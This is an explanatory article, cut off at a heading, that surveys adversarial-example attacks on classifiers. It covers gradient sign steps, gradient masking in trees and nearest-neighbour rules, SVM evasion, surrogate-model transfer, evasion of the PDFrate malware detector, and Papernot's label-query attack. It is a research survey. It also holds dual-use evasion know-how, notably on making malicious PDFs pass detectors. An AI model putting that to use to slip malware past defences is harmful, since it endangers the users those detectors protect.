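# Gradient attacks, non-differentiable classifiers and transfer from surrogate models

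## How gradient attacks work and why a flat output stops them

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Most methods for finding adversarial examples use calculus to work out which small change to the input would most increase the model's error, and then make that change. These methods fail on some widely used models, such as decision trees and nearest-neighbour rules, because the model's answer stays exactly the same under small changes to the input until it flips to a different one. They fail for the same reason on any online service that returns only a final answer. Some designers have counted this as a defence.

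Whether it deserves the name depends on why the attacks stall and whether an attacker can get the missing information elsewhere, for instance from a smooth imitation of the model. Explaining why the attacks stall requires some vocabulary and one example small enough to check by hand.

### Classifiers, scores and access

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of several classes. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, Jha and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a malware detector, which classifies executable files as "benign" or "malware".

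A classifier takes a list of numbers as input. A picture from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 1, one per pixel. Most classifiers compute a score for every class, often a probability, then pick the class with the highest score as the label. Picking a label discards information, because an image that scores 51% for "stop sign" gets the same label as one that scores 99.9%, although the 51% image is probably much easier to push into another class. The inputs at which the label changes form the decision boundary.

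Suppose each input is a single number, and a classifier has two training examples, 0 in class A and 1 in class B. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives a new input the class of the closer training example. Inputs below 0.5 get the label A, inputs above 0.5 get B, and the decision boundary is the single point 0.5. The rule correctly labels the input 0.4 as A. To change that label to B, an attacker has to move the input by a little more than 0.1.

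Attackers usually work under a limit ε, the most that any one component of the input may change. For images, researchers keep ε small enough that a person still sees the same thing. Papernot, Jha and colleagues show an altered picture of a stop sign that a neural network classifies as a yield sign, though people can't tell it from the original.

An attacker's options also depend on what they can see. A white-box attacker knows the model and its parameters, while a black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. *BOSH* (2019), a paper on black-box attacks, calls the access soft-label if the target returns a probability for each class and hard-label if it returns only the chosen class. Hard-label output is also called label-only output. Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018) point out in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack* that many deployed systems are label-only.

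### The gradient sign step

The input gradient is the list of derivatives of a score or a loss with respect to each component of the input. A loss is a number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an input whose class is known. It is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class, so it grows as that probability shrinks. Training a neural network uses gradients of the loss to change the parameters while the input stays fixed. An attacker instead changes the input while the parameters stay fixed. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes the training gradients, computes the input gradient just as quickly.

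Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method. From an input x with correct class y, it computes

x* = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the input gradient. The sign function replaces each derivative with +1 if it is positive, −1 if negative and 0 if zero. Every component with a non-zero derivative therefore moves by the full allowance ε in the direction that raises the loss.

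The reason for keeping only the signs of the derivatives is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum w·x. A perturbation η changes that score by w·η. If each component of η can be at most ε in size, the score changes most when every component has size ε and the same sign as its weight. With n components and weights of average size m, the score then changes by ε·m·n. The total change therefore grows in proportion to the length of the input, even though the limit on each component stays the same.

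Suppose all 784 weights of a digit classifier have size 0.1 and ε is 0.25. The sign step shifts the score by 784 × 0.1 × 0.25, or 19.6. Random noise of plus or minus 0.25 on each pixel mostly cancels out, so its average effect is zero and it typically shifts the score by about 0.7 in either direction. An attacker who loses the gradient and falls back on random guessing therefore typically shifts the score by about 28 times less.

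Logistic regression passes a weighted sum through a smooth S-shaped curve to get a probability. For this kind of model, the sign step is the most damaging perturbation that the limit allows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of ordinary test images and 99% of images altered with ε = 0.25. For neural networks, which are not linear, the step is an approximation that treats the loss as a straight slope over the distance ε. Even so, a maxout network, which is a type of neural network, got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong at the same ε, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

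Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, repeat the sign step many times with a small step size. They compute a new gradient each time and clip the result after every step so that no pixel differs from the original by more than ε. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat the same loop as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimising under a constraint, and start it from random points within the limit. Repeating the step can make the attack much stronger. One network in the 2017 paper correctly classified 92.7% of ordinary images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. A single sign step reduced this to 27.5%, and twenty smaller steps under the same limit reduced it to 0.8%.

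### What a step function does to the step

Gradient attacks need a gradient that is not zero. Many classifiers are piecewise constant, which means that the input space divides into cells and the output is fixed within each cell. *Soft Learning* (Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues, 2026) defines the term this way and counts decision trees, nearest-neighbour rules and random forests among its examples. Inside a cell the output does not vary, so every derivative is zero. On the border between two cells the output jumps, so it has no derivative there. The borders take up no volume, so an input drawn from a continuous range has probability zero of landing on one. Mathematicians therefore say that the gradient is zero "almost everywhere".

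When the gradient is zero, the formula gives x* = x + ε·0 = x, so the attack returns the original input. Raising ε changes nothing because it is multiplied by zero. Repeating the step doesn't help either, because each round starts from the same point and has the same zero gradient.

A decision tree has this kind of flat output. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, 2016) describes how each node of the tree compares one component of the input with a threshold and sends the input left or right. The leaf at the end of the path holds the class. For the two training points at 0 and 1, the tree needs only one test, which gives answer A below 0.5 and answer B otherwise. The inputs 0.4, 0.41 and 0.49 all reach the same leaf and get the same answer, so an attacker can't tell from the output that 0.49 is closer to the threshold.

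Practical systems often combine hundreds of trees. A random forest averages their outputs, while gradient boosting, the method used by the XGBoost and LightGBM libraries, adds them up. The result is still a step function, but its steps are more numerous and smaller, so it may look almost smooth on a plot. Cheng and colleagues write that the gradient of such models "does not exist". *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), which presents a design for detecting network intrusions, more accurately describes the gradient as zero nearly everywhere. Either way, an attacker can't use it to work out how to change the input. The *SHIELD-IDS* design adds XGBoost and LightGBM to a pool of smoother classifiers partly because their gradients give an attacker so little information.

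The nearest-neighbour rule is flat for a slightly different reason, since it does compute something smooth along the way. From 0.4 the distances to the two training points are 0.4 and 0.6. From 0.41 they are 0.41 and 0.59. Both have moved, and in the direction the attacker wants. The rule then asks only which distance is the smallest, and the answer to that question has not changed. *Transferability in Machine Learning* writes the rule as

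f(x) = Y[argmin over z in X of ‖z − x‖²],

where X is the set of training points and Y holds their labels. The argmin, which picks the closest point and discards the distances, is where the slope disappears. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (2020) names this as the main difficulty in measuring how robust such classifiers are, since most existing attacks rely on gradient descent.

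A label-only output has the same effect on any model, even a neural network that is smooth inside. In *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, Goodfellow and Papernot imagine an image classifier with two modes. In the mode that returns probabilities, it might report 99.9% airplane and 0.1% cat. A tiny change to the image slightly changes those probabilities, which is enough to show an attacker how to move the image towards "cat". In the mode that returns only the most likely class, the output is "airplane" both before and after the change.

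Cheng and colleagues explain the problem using the function the attacker minimizes. A common choice is the score of the original class minus the score of the highest-scoring other class, which the attacker tries to push below zero. Say a model gives the input 0.4 a probability of 55% for A and 45% for B. The difference is 0.10, and it shrinks steadily as the input increases. An attacker who sees only labels has to use 1 for the class the model returned and 0 for the other. The difference is then 1 at every point up to the boundary and −1 at every point beyond it, so gradient descent cannot start because the slope is zero.

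An attacker who cannot compute a derivative can estimate it by sending two nearby inputs, x and x + h, and dividing the change in output by h. This works well when the target returns smooth scores. It fails with labels because, as Cheng and colleagues note, labels are insensitive to small changes in the input. In the example, any step to the right shorter than 0.1 leaves the label at A, so the estimate is exactly zero. A longer step changes the label to B, but the attacker has then found the boundary by trial. This is easy when the input has one component and much harder when it has 784, because most single-pixel changes do not cross the boundary.

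### Three things called "non-differentiable"

Papers use "non-differentiable" to describe label-only outputs, scores that are themselves step functions, and training losses with a kink, and an attacker faces a different situation in each case.

A label-only output hides the model's scores from the attacker, but those scores may well be smooth. Anyone who obtains the model's parameters can then compute the input gradient and attack as usual, so the limited protection works only against attackers who don't have the parameters.

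Full white-box access to a tree or a nearest-neighbour rule gives an attacker the exact thresholds or the complete training set, but the derivative of the output is still zero. Cheng and colleagues therefore observe that existing gradient-based methods could not attack boosted trees "even in the white-box setting". That statement applies only to gradient-based methods. Someone who can read the thresholds of the example tree can see, without a gradient, that 0.5 is the number to cross.

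A kink, a corner where a function has no derivative, is a much milder defect. The most common building block of modern neural networks, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), has a kink at zero because it outputs zero for negative numbers and passes positive numbers through unchanged. Mądry and colleagues address kinks in an appendix, because their mathematical argument for adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels) assumes a loss without corners. They argue that the corners have measure zero, so training will never hit one in practice. They are writing about gradients with respect to the parameters, but kinks don't stop attacks on the input either. In the same paper, an attack reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 92.7% to 0.8%.

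What matters to an attacker is the slope at the points where a derivative exists. The size of the set without one can't be what matters, because it is negligible for both kinks and jumps. Suppose the example classifier gave class B a score equal to x, cut off at 0 and at 1. This score has no derivative at 0 or 1, but its slope at 0.4 is 1, which a sign step can follow. The tree has no derivative at 0.5, and its slope is 0 everywhere else, so a sign step has no direction to follow.

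Distinguishing the three also prevents a common confusion about support vector machines. *Transferability in Machine Learning* lists them as non-differentiable, alongside decision trees and nearest neighbours, but the score of a linear support vector machine has a constant, non-zero gradient.

### The same rule with a slope

The nearest-neighbour rule has no useful gradient because it uses an argmin. *Transferability in Machine Learning* provides one by replacing the argmin with a "soft-min", in which every training point counts towards its own class and closer points have more weight. The weight of a training point z is exp(−‖z − x‖²), where x is the input. Dividing each class's total weight by the sum of all the weights gives its probability.

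With the two training points of the example, the weight for A is exp(−x²) and the weight for B is exp(−(1 − x)²). The probability of class B is therefore

P(B) = exp(−(1 − x)²) / [exp(−x²) + exp(−(1 − x)²)] = 1 / (1 + exp(1 − 2x)).

The squared terms in x cancel, and what remains is the sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, applied to 2x − 1. At the input 0.4 this gives sigmoid(−0.2), or about 0.45. The soft rule still answers A, with 55%, but now it also has a slope. The derivative of P(B) is 2·P(B)·(1 − P(B)), which at 0.4 comes to about 0.495. The loss for the correct class A rises in the same direction, so its gradient has the sign +1. With ε = 0.15 the sign step gives

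x* = 0.4 + 0.15 · (+1) = 0.55.

Finally, the attacker gives 0.55 to the original rule, which has no slope. This input is 0.55 from the training point 0 and 0.45 from the training point 1, so the rule answers B. The attack failed when it used only the original rule, but it succeeds against that rule when it takes its direction from a different function.

The hard rule is a limiting case of the soft one. Multiplying the squared distance in each weight by a sharpness c changes the probability of B to sigmoid(c·(2x − 1)). As c grows, this curve approaches the hard rule's step.

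| Sharpness c | P(B) at 0.4 | Slope at 0.4 | P(B) at 0.55 | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.495 | 0.525 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 2.1 | 0.73 | 0.5 |
| 100 | 0.000000002 | 0.0000004 | 0.99995 | 0.5 |
| hard rule | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

At c = 100 the slope is tiny, but it still has a sign, which is all the sign step uses. At c = 1,000 the probability at 0.4 is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero, and the slope also becomes zero. The boundary is at 0.5 in every row, so 0.55 is still on the wrong side of it even when the slope is zero and the attack can't use it to find the boundary.

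The two boundaries coincide here because the example is symmetrical. Adding a second training point of class A at 0 leaves the hard rule unchanged, but the soft rule now counts two votes for A, and its boundary moves to about 0.85 when c = 1. The step from 0.4 to 0.55 no longer fools the soft rule, but it still fools the hard one because the soft rule's slope at 0.4 still points to the right. A smooth stand-in can therefore have its boundary in quite the wrong place and still supply a usable direction, at least in one dimension, where there are only two directions to choose from.

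The same distinction applies to the "partial adversarial immunity" that Aledhari and colleagues claim for their system, a weighted combination of many kinds of classifier. Under their theorem, the combined answer stays correct if piecewise-constant members hold more than half of the weight, those members agree on the correct class, and ε is small enough that the altered input stays in the same cell for each of them. The proof uses the zero gradient to show that these members give the attacker no signal. But the condition on ε already keeps their outputs unchanged, whatever method produced the perturbation. For the input 0.4, the condition is that ε is below 0.1, and no attack succeeds within that limit. Once ε exceeds 0.1, the theorem no longer applies, even though the slope at 0.4 is still zero.

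Goodfellow and Papernot reach the same conclusion about their airplane classifier when they explain the term gradient masking. After the switch in modes, the classifier still labels the same images as cats, but the attacker has fewer clues about where those images are.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found the same effect on real data in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained XGBoost to recognise phishing addresses from 48 features, then measured its accuracy under each attack, averaged over perturbation sizes from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. Accuracy was 0.981 without an attack and averaged 0.980 under an attack that estimates the gradient from small probes of the score. In a separate run, re-estimating the gradient 200 times instead of 20 did not change the result. The average fell to 0.362 under an attack that needs no gradient, which makes random changes and keeps those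 that raise the loss.

The random attack had 150 queries per input and the gradient-estimating attack had roughly 980 for each perturbation size, so a shortage of queries does not explain why the gradient-estimating attack failed. The exact figures should be treated with some caution, because they come from single runs on 300 test inputs and the perturbations did not have to correspond to addresses that could really exist. But the gap is too wide for that to matter much, and it was nearly as wide on a set of encrypted network traffic, at 0.997 against 0.438. It was smaller for a random forest on the phishing data, at 0.915 against 0.793, which Rajhans and Khawarev attribute to the smoother boundaries that averaging produces. A forest is still piecewise constant, but with 200 trees its steps are small and close together, so a probe of finite length is more likely to cross one.

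## 2013–2014: Attacks on support vector machines and the first surrogate models

By 2014 attackers could get around a missing gradient by computing their attack on a different kind of model. That year two researchers in Tübingen fooled an online malware detector built from decision trees. They altered files to evade a support vector machine, then submitted them to the detector. Their gradient method came from a 2013 paper on attacking support vector machines, which do have a usable gradient, though they are sometimes grouped with models that don't.

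### The score of a support vector machine

A support vector machine (SVM) in its simplest form separates two classes with a flat boundary, which is a line when the inputs have two components and a plane when they have three. Its score is

g(x) = w·x + b,

where w holds one weight per component and b is a constant. The label is +1 if the score is zero or more, and −1 otherwise. Many flat boundaries may separate the same training data. The training procedure looks for the one with the widest margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest training point, because a wide margin generally means fewer errors on new inputs. The training points on the margin, or on the wrong side of it, fix the boundary by themselves. The "support vectors" in the name are such points.

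Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013) worked out the gradient of this score in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*. For a linear SVM, the gradient is w at every input.

Suppose w = (3, 4) and b = −5, and the attacker holds the input x = (3, 1). Its score is 3·3 + 4·1 − 5 = 8, so the label is +1. The vector w has length 5, which means that each unit of distance travelled against w lowers the score by 5. The boundary is therefore 8/5 = 1.6 away. Moving that far gives

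(3, 1) − 1.6 · (0.6, 0.8) = (2.04, −0.28),

where the score is 6.12 − 1.12 − 5 = 0. Any longer step in the same direction changes the label.

This is the shortest straight line to the boundary, but an attacker can also use the same gradient under a different limit. If each component may change by at most ε, the sign step from the previous section lowers both components equally and needs an ε of about 1.14 to reach the boundary. If the limit applies to the sum of all changes, the attacker should change only the second component, which has the larger weight, and lower it by 2.

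SVMs can also draw curved boundaries. They then compare the input with the support vectors through a kernel k, a function that measures how similar two inputs are:

g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ) + b.

Here xᵢ is a training point, yᵢ is its class (+1 or −1), and αᵢ is a weight found in training, which is nonzero only for support vectors. The gradient is the same sum with each kernel replaced by its own gradient, ∇g(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ ∇k(x, xᵢ), so the score has a gradient wherever the kernel has one. Biggio and colleagues give three common cases.

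| Kernel | k(x, xᵢ) | ∇k(x, xᵢ) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | x·xᵢ | xᵢ |
| Polynomial | (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ | p (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹ xᵢ |
| Radial (RBF) | exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) | −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²) (x − xᵢ) |

With the linear kernel, the sum is Σ αᵢ yᵢ xᵢ, which is w again. The radial kernel is the same exponential that smoothed the nearest-neighbour rule in the previous section, with γ in place of the sharpness c. With this kernel, a step against the gradient moves an input of class +1 away from the support vectors of its own class and towards those of the other class, and the closest support vectors usually have the most influence.

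### Why some papers call it non-differentiable

*Transferability in Machine Learning* classes SVMs as non-differentiable all the same. Its definition of a linear SVM explains why. For each class k it writes

fₖ(x) = sgn(w[k]·x + bₖ),

so it counts the sign function as part of the model. The output is then +1 or −1, as flat as a decision tree's. But the attack in the same paper is

x* = x − ε · w[k] / ‖w[k]‖,

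where ε is the total length of the step. With ε = 1.6 this is exactly the move from (3, 1) to (2.04, −0.28). It follows the gradient of the score inside the sign function.

The paper also applies the standard inconsistently. It lists logistic regression and neural networks as differentiable, although they also end by picking a label, which is not a differentiable step. The score that a linear SVM computes before that step is differentiable too. The paper's own SVM needs these scores, because it trains one classifier for each of the ten digits and returns the digit with the highest confidence. Outputs of +1 and −1 would not be enough to rank ten digits.

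People may also have the training loss in mind. SVMs are trained with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·g(x)), which has a kink where y·g(x) equals 1. In *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) study poisoning, an attack that plants harmful examples in the training data, and avoid the kink by differentiating only where the loss is above zero. An attacker who alters inputs to a trained model doesn't need the hinge loss.

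Using the hinge loss for the attack would be a mistake. At (3, 1) the score is 8, so the hinge loss is max(0, 1 − 8) = 0, and it stays at zero until the score falls to 1. A sign step on this loss returns the input unchanged, as it does on a tree, even though the gradient of the score is (3, 4). A tester who used the training loss in a standard attack could easily mistake the attack's failure for robustness.

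### Narrow kernels, the real exception

Gradient descent on the score fails against some SVMs because their radial kernel is too narrow. A large γ makes the kernel narrow, so similarity falls off quickly with distance. A support vector at distance 5 with weight 1 contributes a gradient of length 10γ·exp(−25γ), which is about 0.14 at γ = 0.05 and about 0.00002 at γ = 0.5. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, show that a large γ leaves flat regions between the classes where the score is close to zero and an attack can get stuck.

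An attacker can rescale a tiny gradient, so its size alone is a small problem, but the gradient can also point away from the boundary. In the previous section's example, the two training points are 0 in class A and 1 in class B, with weights of +1 and −1. The score is exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²), which is positive on the A side, and the boundary is at 0.5 for every γ. At the input −0.1, the slope is −0.46 when γ = 1, so an attacker who wants a lower score moves right, towards the boundary. When γ = 10, the slope is +1.8, so the attacker moves left, where the score approaches zero but never crosses it. Han and Rubinstein derive a formula for the γ at which the direction flips, and for this input it gives almost exactly 2.

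They also ran a gradient attack on SVMs that separate handwritten 1s from 2s, and counted how many 1s it could turn into 2s within 30 steps.

| Kernel | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 99.3% | 100% |
| Radial, γ = 0.05 | 99.5% | 100% |
| Radial, γ = 0.1 | 99.8% | 90.1% |
| Radial, γ = 0.125 | 99.5% | 36.3% |
| Radial, γ = 0.5 | 98.6% | 1.5% |

Han and Rubinstein's next experiment showed that the near-immunity in this table, achieved with a loss of about one percentage point of accuracy, does not hold up against a different attack, at least for models with more than two classes. With ten digits, an attack that lowers the score of the current class often lowers the runner-up's score as well, so their order doesn't change. They therefore followed the gradient of the ratio between the two scores. On radial SVMs with γ = 0.5, ordinary gradient descent had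 succeeded on about 24% of test images, while the ratio attack succeeded on all of them. The average total change to an image was about 18 brightness units (on a scale where one pixel runs from 0 to 1), much the same as in the successful ordinary attacks. This is a case of gradient masking, because the misclassified images existed but the ordinary gradient did not lead to them.

A two-class SVM's scores are exact opposites, so the ratio attack cannot run on it and provides no check on the 1.5% in the table. On digits from US postal envelopes, the attack raised success only from 38.2% to 71.2%, because the runner-up class's score was negative and a falling ratio no longer meant that the two classes were getting closer. The attack did work without access to the target. Han and Rubinstein trained five radial SVMs on separate sets of 10,000 images, and attacks computed on one fooled another 65%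 to 72% of the time.

### Attacks with full and with limited knowledge

In 2013, Biggio and colleagues encountered flat scores and built a remedy into their attack. They studied detectors that label a sample as malicious (+1) or legitimate (−1). The attacker starts from a malicious sample and lowers its score as far as possible within a limit on the total change. This lowers the score further than evasion requires, because the defender could catch a sample just past the boundary by shifting the threshold slightly.

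In Biggio and colleagues' perfect-knowledge scenario, the attacker has the model and its parameters and runs gradient descent on the true score g. In the limited-knowledge scenario, the attacker knows the type of model and its features (the numbers the detector extracts from each sample), but has neither the parameters nor the training data. The attacker gathers similar samples, for example by recording network traffic or collecting emails, and trains a surrogate on them. The attacker then runs gradient descent on the surrogate's score ĝ and sends the resulting sample to the target. If the target answers queries, Biggio and colleagues advise training the surrogate on the target's labels instead of the true ones, because the aim is to copy the target.

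Descending on ĝ alone is risky. Training data constrain a score only near the data, so a long descent can end in an empty region where the score is flat or where surrogate and target disagree. The attack therefore minimises

F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h),

where the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels legitimate. The added term estimates how densely legitimate samples populate the neighbourhood of x. The setting h controls how far the influence of each sample reaches, and λ controls how much the term counts. Each round takes a step of fixed length against the gradient of F and, if the result exceeds the limit on changes, moves it back to the edge of what is allowed. The search stops when F no longer falls appreciably.

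Without the density term, an attack on a linear SVM that distinguished 3s from 7s produced an altered 3 that fooled the SVM but barely resembled a 7. Adding the term turned the image into a blend of the two digits.

The main experiment was on malware in PDF files. The features were counts of about 100 keywords that describe the structure of a file. Removing an object from a PDF can break the file, so the attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 in all. Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate files, split them in half five times for training and testing, and set each detector's threshold so that it raised a false alarm on 0.5% of legitimate files.

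With perfect knowledge and no density term, the attacker "almost always" evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords. As in the worked example with a limit on the sum of changes, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight, usually /Linearized, and would have moved to the next one once that keyword's count reached the cap of 100. SVMs with a radial kernel took somewhat more additions to evade. In the limited-knowledge scenario, the surrogate was trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target, but the evasion rate was only slightly lower.

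Neural networks at first looked much safer than either kind of SVM. Biggio and colleagues attributed this to flat regions in the networks' scores. The score g is the output of a sigmoid, whose slope is g(1 − g), so at a score of 0.9999 the slope is about 0.0001. For many malicious files, gradient descent therefore stopped almost immediately. Adding the density term gave the descent a slope to follow, and evasion rose clearly even though the networks had not changed. This is also gradient masking, recorded before the term was in common use.

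The experiment provides less evidence about the value of querying the target. The detectors classified almost every test file correctly, so their labels were nearly the same as the true ones, and surrogates trained on the true labels did about as well. The surrogate was also the same type of model as the target, and both were smooth, so it made up for parameters the attacker didn't have, not for a missing gradient. Biggio and colleagues expected that something like the density term could help extend their attack to decision trees and nearest neighbours, but they did not try it.

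### A smooth surrogate for a forest

In *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, Šrndić and Laskov (2014) attacked PDFrate, an online research service that estimated how likely a PDF file was to be malicious. PDFrate used a random forest of 1,000 decision trees, and its score was the share that voted "malicious". Gradient descent cannot run on such a forest, as they point out, so they ran it on an SVM with a radial kernel instead.

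PDFrate's designers had publicly documented 135 of its 202 features, and Šrndić and Laskov found a way to set 35 of them freely and to increase another 33. PDF readers start at the end of a file and jump from there to an index of its contents, while PDFrate searched the raw bytes from beginning to end. Text inserted between the index and the closing section therefore changed what PDFrate counted without changing what a PDF reader displayed or executed. A separate malware analysis service confirmed that the altered files still worked as malware.

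The attackers trained one SVM on a substitute collection of about 10,000 files, with malware from the scanning service VirusTotal and legitimate files from web searches. They trained another on PDFrate's training files, which were publicly available. They then ran the 2013 attack, including its density term, on 100 malicious files from PDFrate's training set. Before the attack, PDFrate gave all but three of these files a score of 100%.

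| What the attacker had, besides the features | Method | Median PDFrate score after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Similar files | Gradient attack on an SVM | about 34% |
| PDFrate's training files | Gradient attack on an SVM | about 29% |
| Similar files | Imitation of legitimate files | about 42% |
| PDFrate's training files and a copy of its forest | Imitation of legitimate files | about 28% |

The imitation attack uses no gradient. It copies the feature values of a legitimate file into the malicious one, repeats this with 30 legitimate files, and keeps the version that a local classifier rates least malicious. An attacker with a near-copy of the forest did only about one percentage point better than an attacker who replaced the forest with an SVM trained on the same files. PDFrate published no threshold for calling a file malicious, but with a threshold of 50%, at least three quarters of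 the files from either gradient attack would have passed as harmless.

The SVM trained on similar files was a poor copy of the target. It classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files correctly, and it misclassified more than a quarter of the 100 malicious files as harmless before the attack altered them. The attack still worked. As in the one-dimensional example of the previous section, the surrogate pointed in the right direction despite its misplaced boundary, this time with dozens of adjustable features. But the poor fit made the attack less effective. Although it pushed every file far into the region that the SVM classified as harmless, about a third of the trees in the forest typically still voted "malicious".

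It is unclear how much of the drop was due to the SVM's gradient. The density term pulls files towards legitimate ones regardless of the SVM's score, and Šrndić and Laskov did not run the attack without it. The gap between 42% and 34% suggests that the gradient helped, but the two methods differ in other ways. They also tested only one service, whose features were largely public. Against a detector with secret features, the attacker would first have to find out what to change.

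A limit on queries would not have stopped the attack, because the attackers computed everything offline and sent PDFrate only the finished files. PDFrate's designers had proposed another defense, training the forest on malicious files altered in the way they expected an attacker to alter them. Šrndić and Laskov rebuilt this defense and found that it worked against the expected alteration, but accuracy fell below 10% against their own imitation attack. Later attackers found ways to search a forest's structure directly, without a surrogate.

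### Transfer between neural networks

Šrndić and Laskov expected an attack on one model to carry over to another because different learning methods pick up the same statistical regularities from the data. Neural network researchers were finding the same effect, known as transfer. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing it in 2013. They found that one adversarial example often fools networks with different architectures, and even networks trained on different parts of the data.

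This was puzzling at the time, because two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share adversarial examples if these lay in small, isolated pockets of the input space. Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image along the direction of the sign step, varying ε, and found that the wrong answers filled long unbroken stretches. On their account, a perturbation only has to be large enough and point roughly the same way as the gradient of the target's loss.

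A surrogate that only roughly matches the SVM with weights (3, 4) can still guide an attack on it. Suppose the surrogate has weights (4, 3). Moving the input one unit against them lowers the target's score by 3·0.8 + 4·0.6 = 4.8, compared with 5 for the ideal direction, so the attacker reaches the boundary after 1.67 units instead of 1.6. With a surrogate that has learned only the first component, with weights (1, 0), the attacker needs 2.67 units. An imperfect surrogate means the attacker has to change the input more, and whether the attack succeeds depends on how large a change the attacker can make.

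Goodfellow and colleagues tested transfer on MNIST digits with ε = 0.25. They trained twelve networks that differed only in their random starting conditions and combined their predictions. The combined classifier had an error rate of 91.1% on images altered to fool all twelve networks together, and still 87.9% on images altered to fool just one of them.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether different models make the same mistakes, by running images altered to fool a maxout network through a softmax classifier, which is logistic regression for more than two classes. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time, compared with the 11% expected from guessing uniformly among the nine wrong digits. Goodfellow and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks behave much like a linear classifier trained on the same data. A network built from radial units,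 which respond only near particular points, matched the maxout network's wrong digit only 54.3% of the time when both were wrong. Sign steps computed on the radial network itself made it misclassify 55.4% of images, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images.

Transfer was already uneven in these experiments. Images made for an ordinary maxout network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and images made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time.

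An attacker who trains a surrogate on independent data therefore "relies somewhat on luck", as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* puts it. Training on the target's answers makes success more likely, because each query can bring the surrogate's boundary closer to the target's. But the attacker still needs realistic inputs to send, and in 2013 and 2014 attackers had to collect them. In 2016 Papernot and colleagues reduced the number they had to collect to a handful of starting examples by generating the remaining queries synthetically.

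## 2016: Training a surrogate from the target's labels

The attackers who fooled PDFrate collected about 10,000 files to train a surrogate on. In February 2016 Papernot and colleagues released an attack that starts with about a hundred unlabelled inputs and gets the rest of the surrogate's training data by sending inputs to the target and recording the labels. The attacker doesn't need the target's scores or training data, or to know what kind of model it is. The final version of the paper appeared in 2017 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. By then the researchers had tried the attack on services run by three companies and had introduced the term "gradient masking" for the defences it gets around.

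### How the attacker chooses what to send

An attacker with unlimited queries could copy any classifier by sending it every possible input, but for a picture of 784 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, that would take about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ queries. Papernot and colleagues tried random inputs drawn from Gaussian noise instead, and the surrogates failed to learn from the labels, probably because noise doesn't resemble the inputs the target was built for.

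Their procedure starts from realistic inputs and spreads out from them:

1. Collect a small seed set, for example ten pictures of each digit.
2. Choose a kind of surrogate that suits the task, such as a convolutional neural network for images.
3. Send the inputs to the target and record the label of each.
4. Train the surrogate on these inputs and labels.
5. Make one new input from each existing one by moving it a short way in the direction in which the surrogate's output changes fastest. Add the new inputs to the set and return to step 3.

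The new input in step 5 is

x_new = x + λ · sign(J(x)[label]).

J is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every surrogate score with respect to every input component. The attacker uses only the row for the class that the target returned. The step length λ was 0.1 in most of the experiments. The formula closely resembles the fast gradient sign step, but here the attacker uses the moved input only as a query. Papernot and colleagues reason that training the surrogate takes the most examples where its output varies the most, so labels there are more useful than labels elsewhere.

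The one-dimensional target from the earlier sections shows how the loop corrects a surrogate. The target labels inputs below 0.5 as A and inputs above it as B. Suppose the attacker's seeds are 0.1, labeled A, and 0.64, labeled B. The surrogate is a smooth S-shaped curve with its boundary halfway between the closest A and the closest B, at 0.37. With λ = −0.1, the seeds move towards that boundary, to 0.2 and 0.54. The target labels them A and B, as the surrogate predicted, so the boundary stays at 0.37. In the second round, the newest points move to 0.3 and 0.44. The surrogate predicts B for 0.44, but the target labels it A. After retraining, the closest pair is 0.44 and 0.54, and the surrogate's boundary is at 0.49.

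A sign step on this surrogate now carries the input 0.4 over the target's boundary, just as a step on the soft-min rule did.

With a positive λ, the first new points in this example would have been 0 and 0.74, because a positive λ raises the surrogate's score for the label the target gave. Their labels would not have helped locate a boundary between 0.1 and 0.64. A fixed positive λ did work on images, which have far more directions to explore, but a later refinement that alternates the sign of λ worked better.

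The procedure differentiates only the surrogate, both when it makes new inputs and when it computes the final attack. The target only has to supply labels, so it can be a decision tree or a nearest-neighbour rule as well as a neural network. However, surrogates matched decision trees much less closely than they matched other targets.

### How many labels it takes

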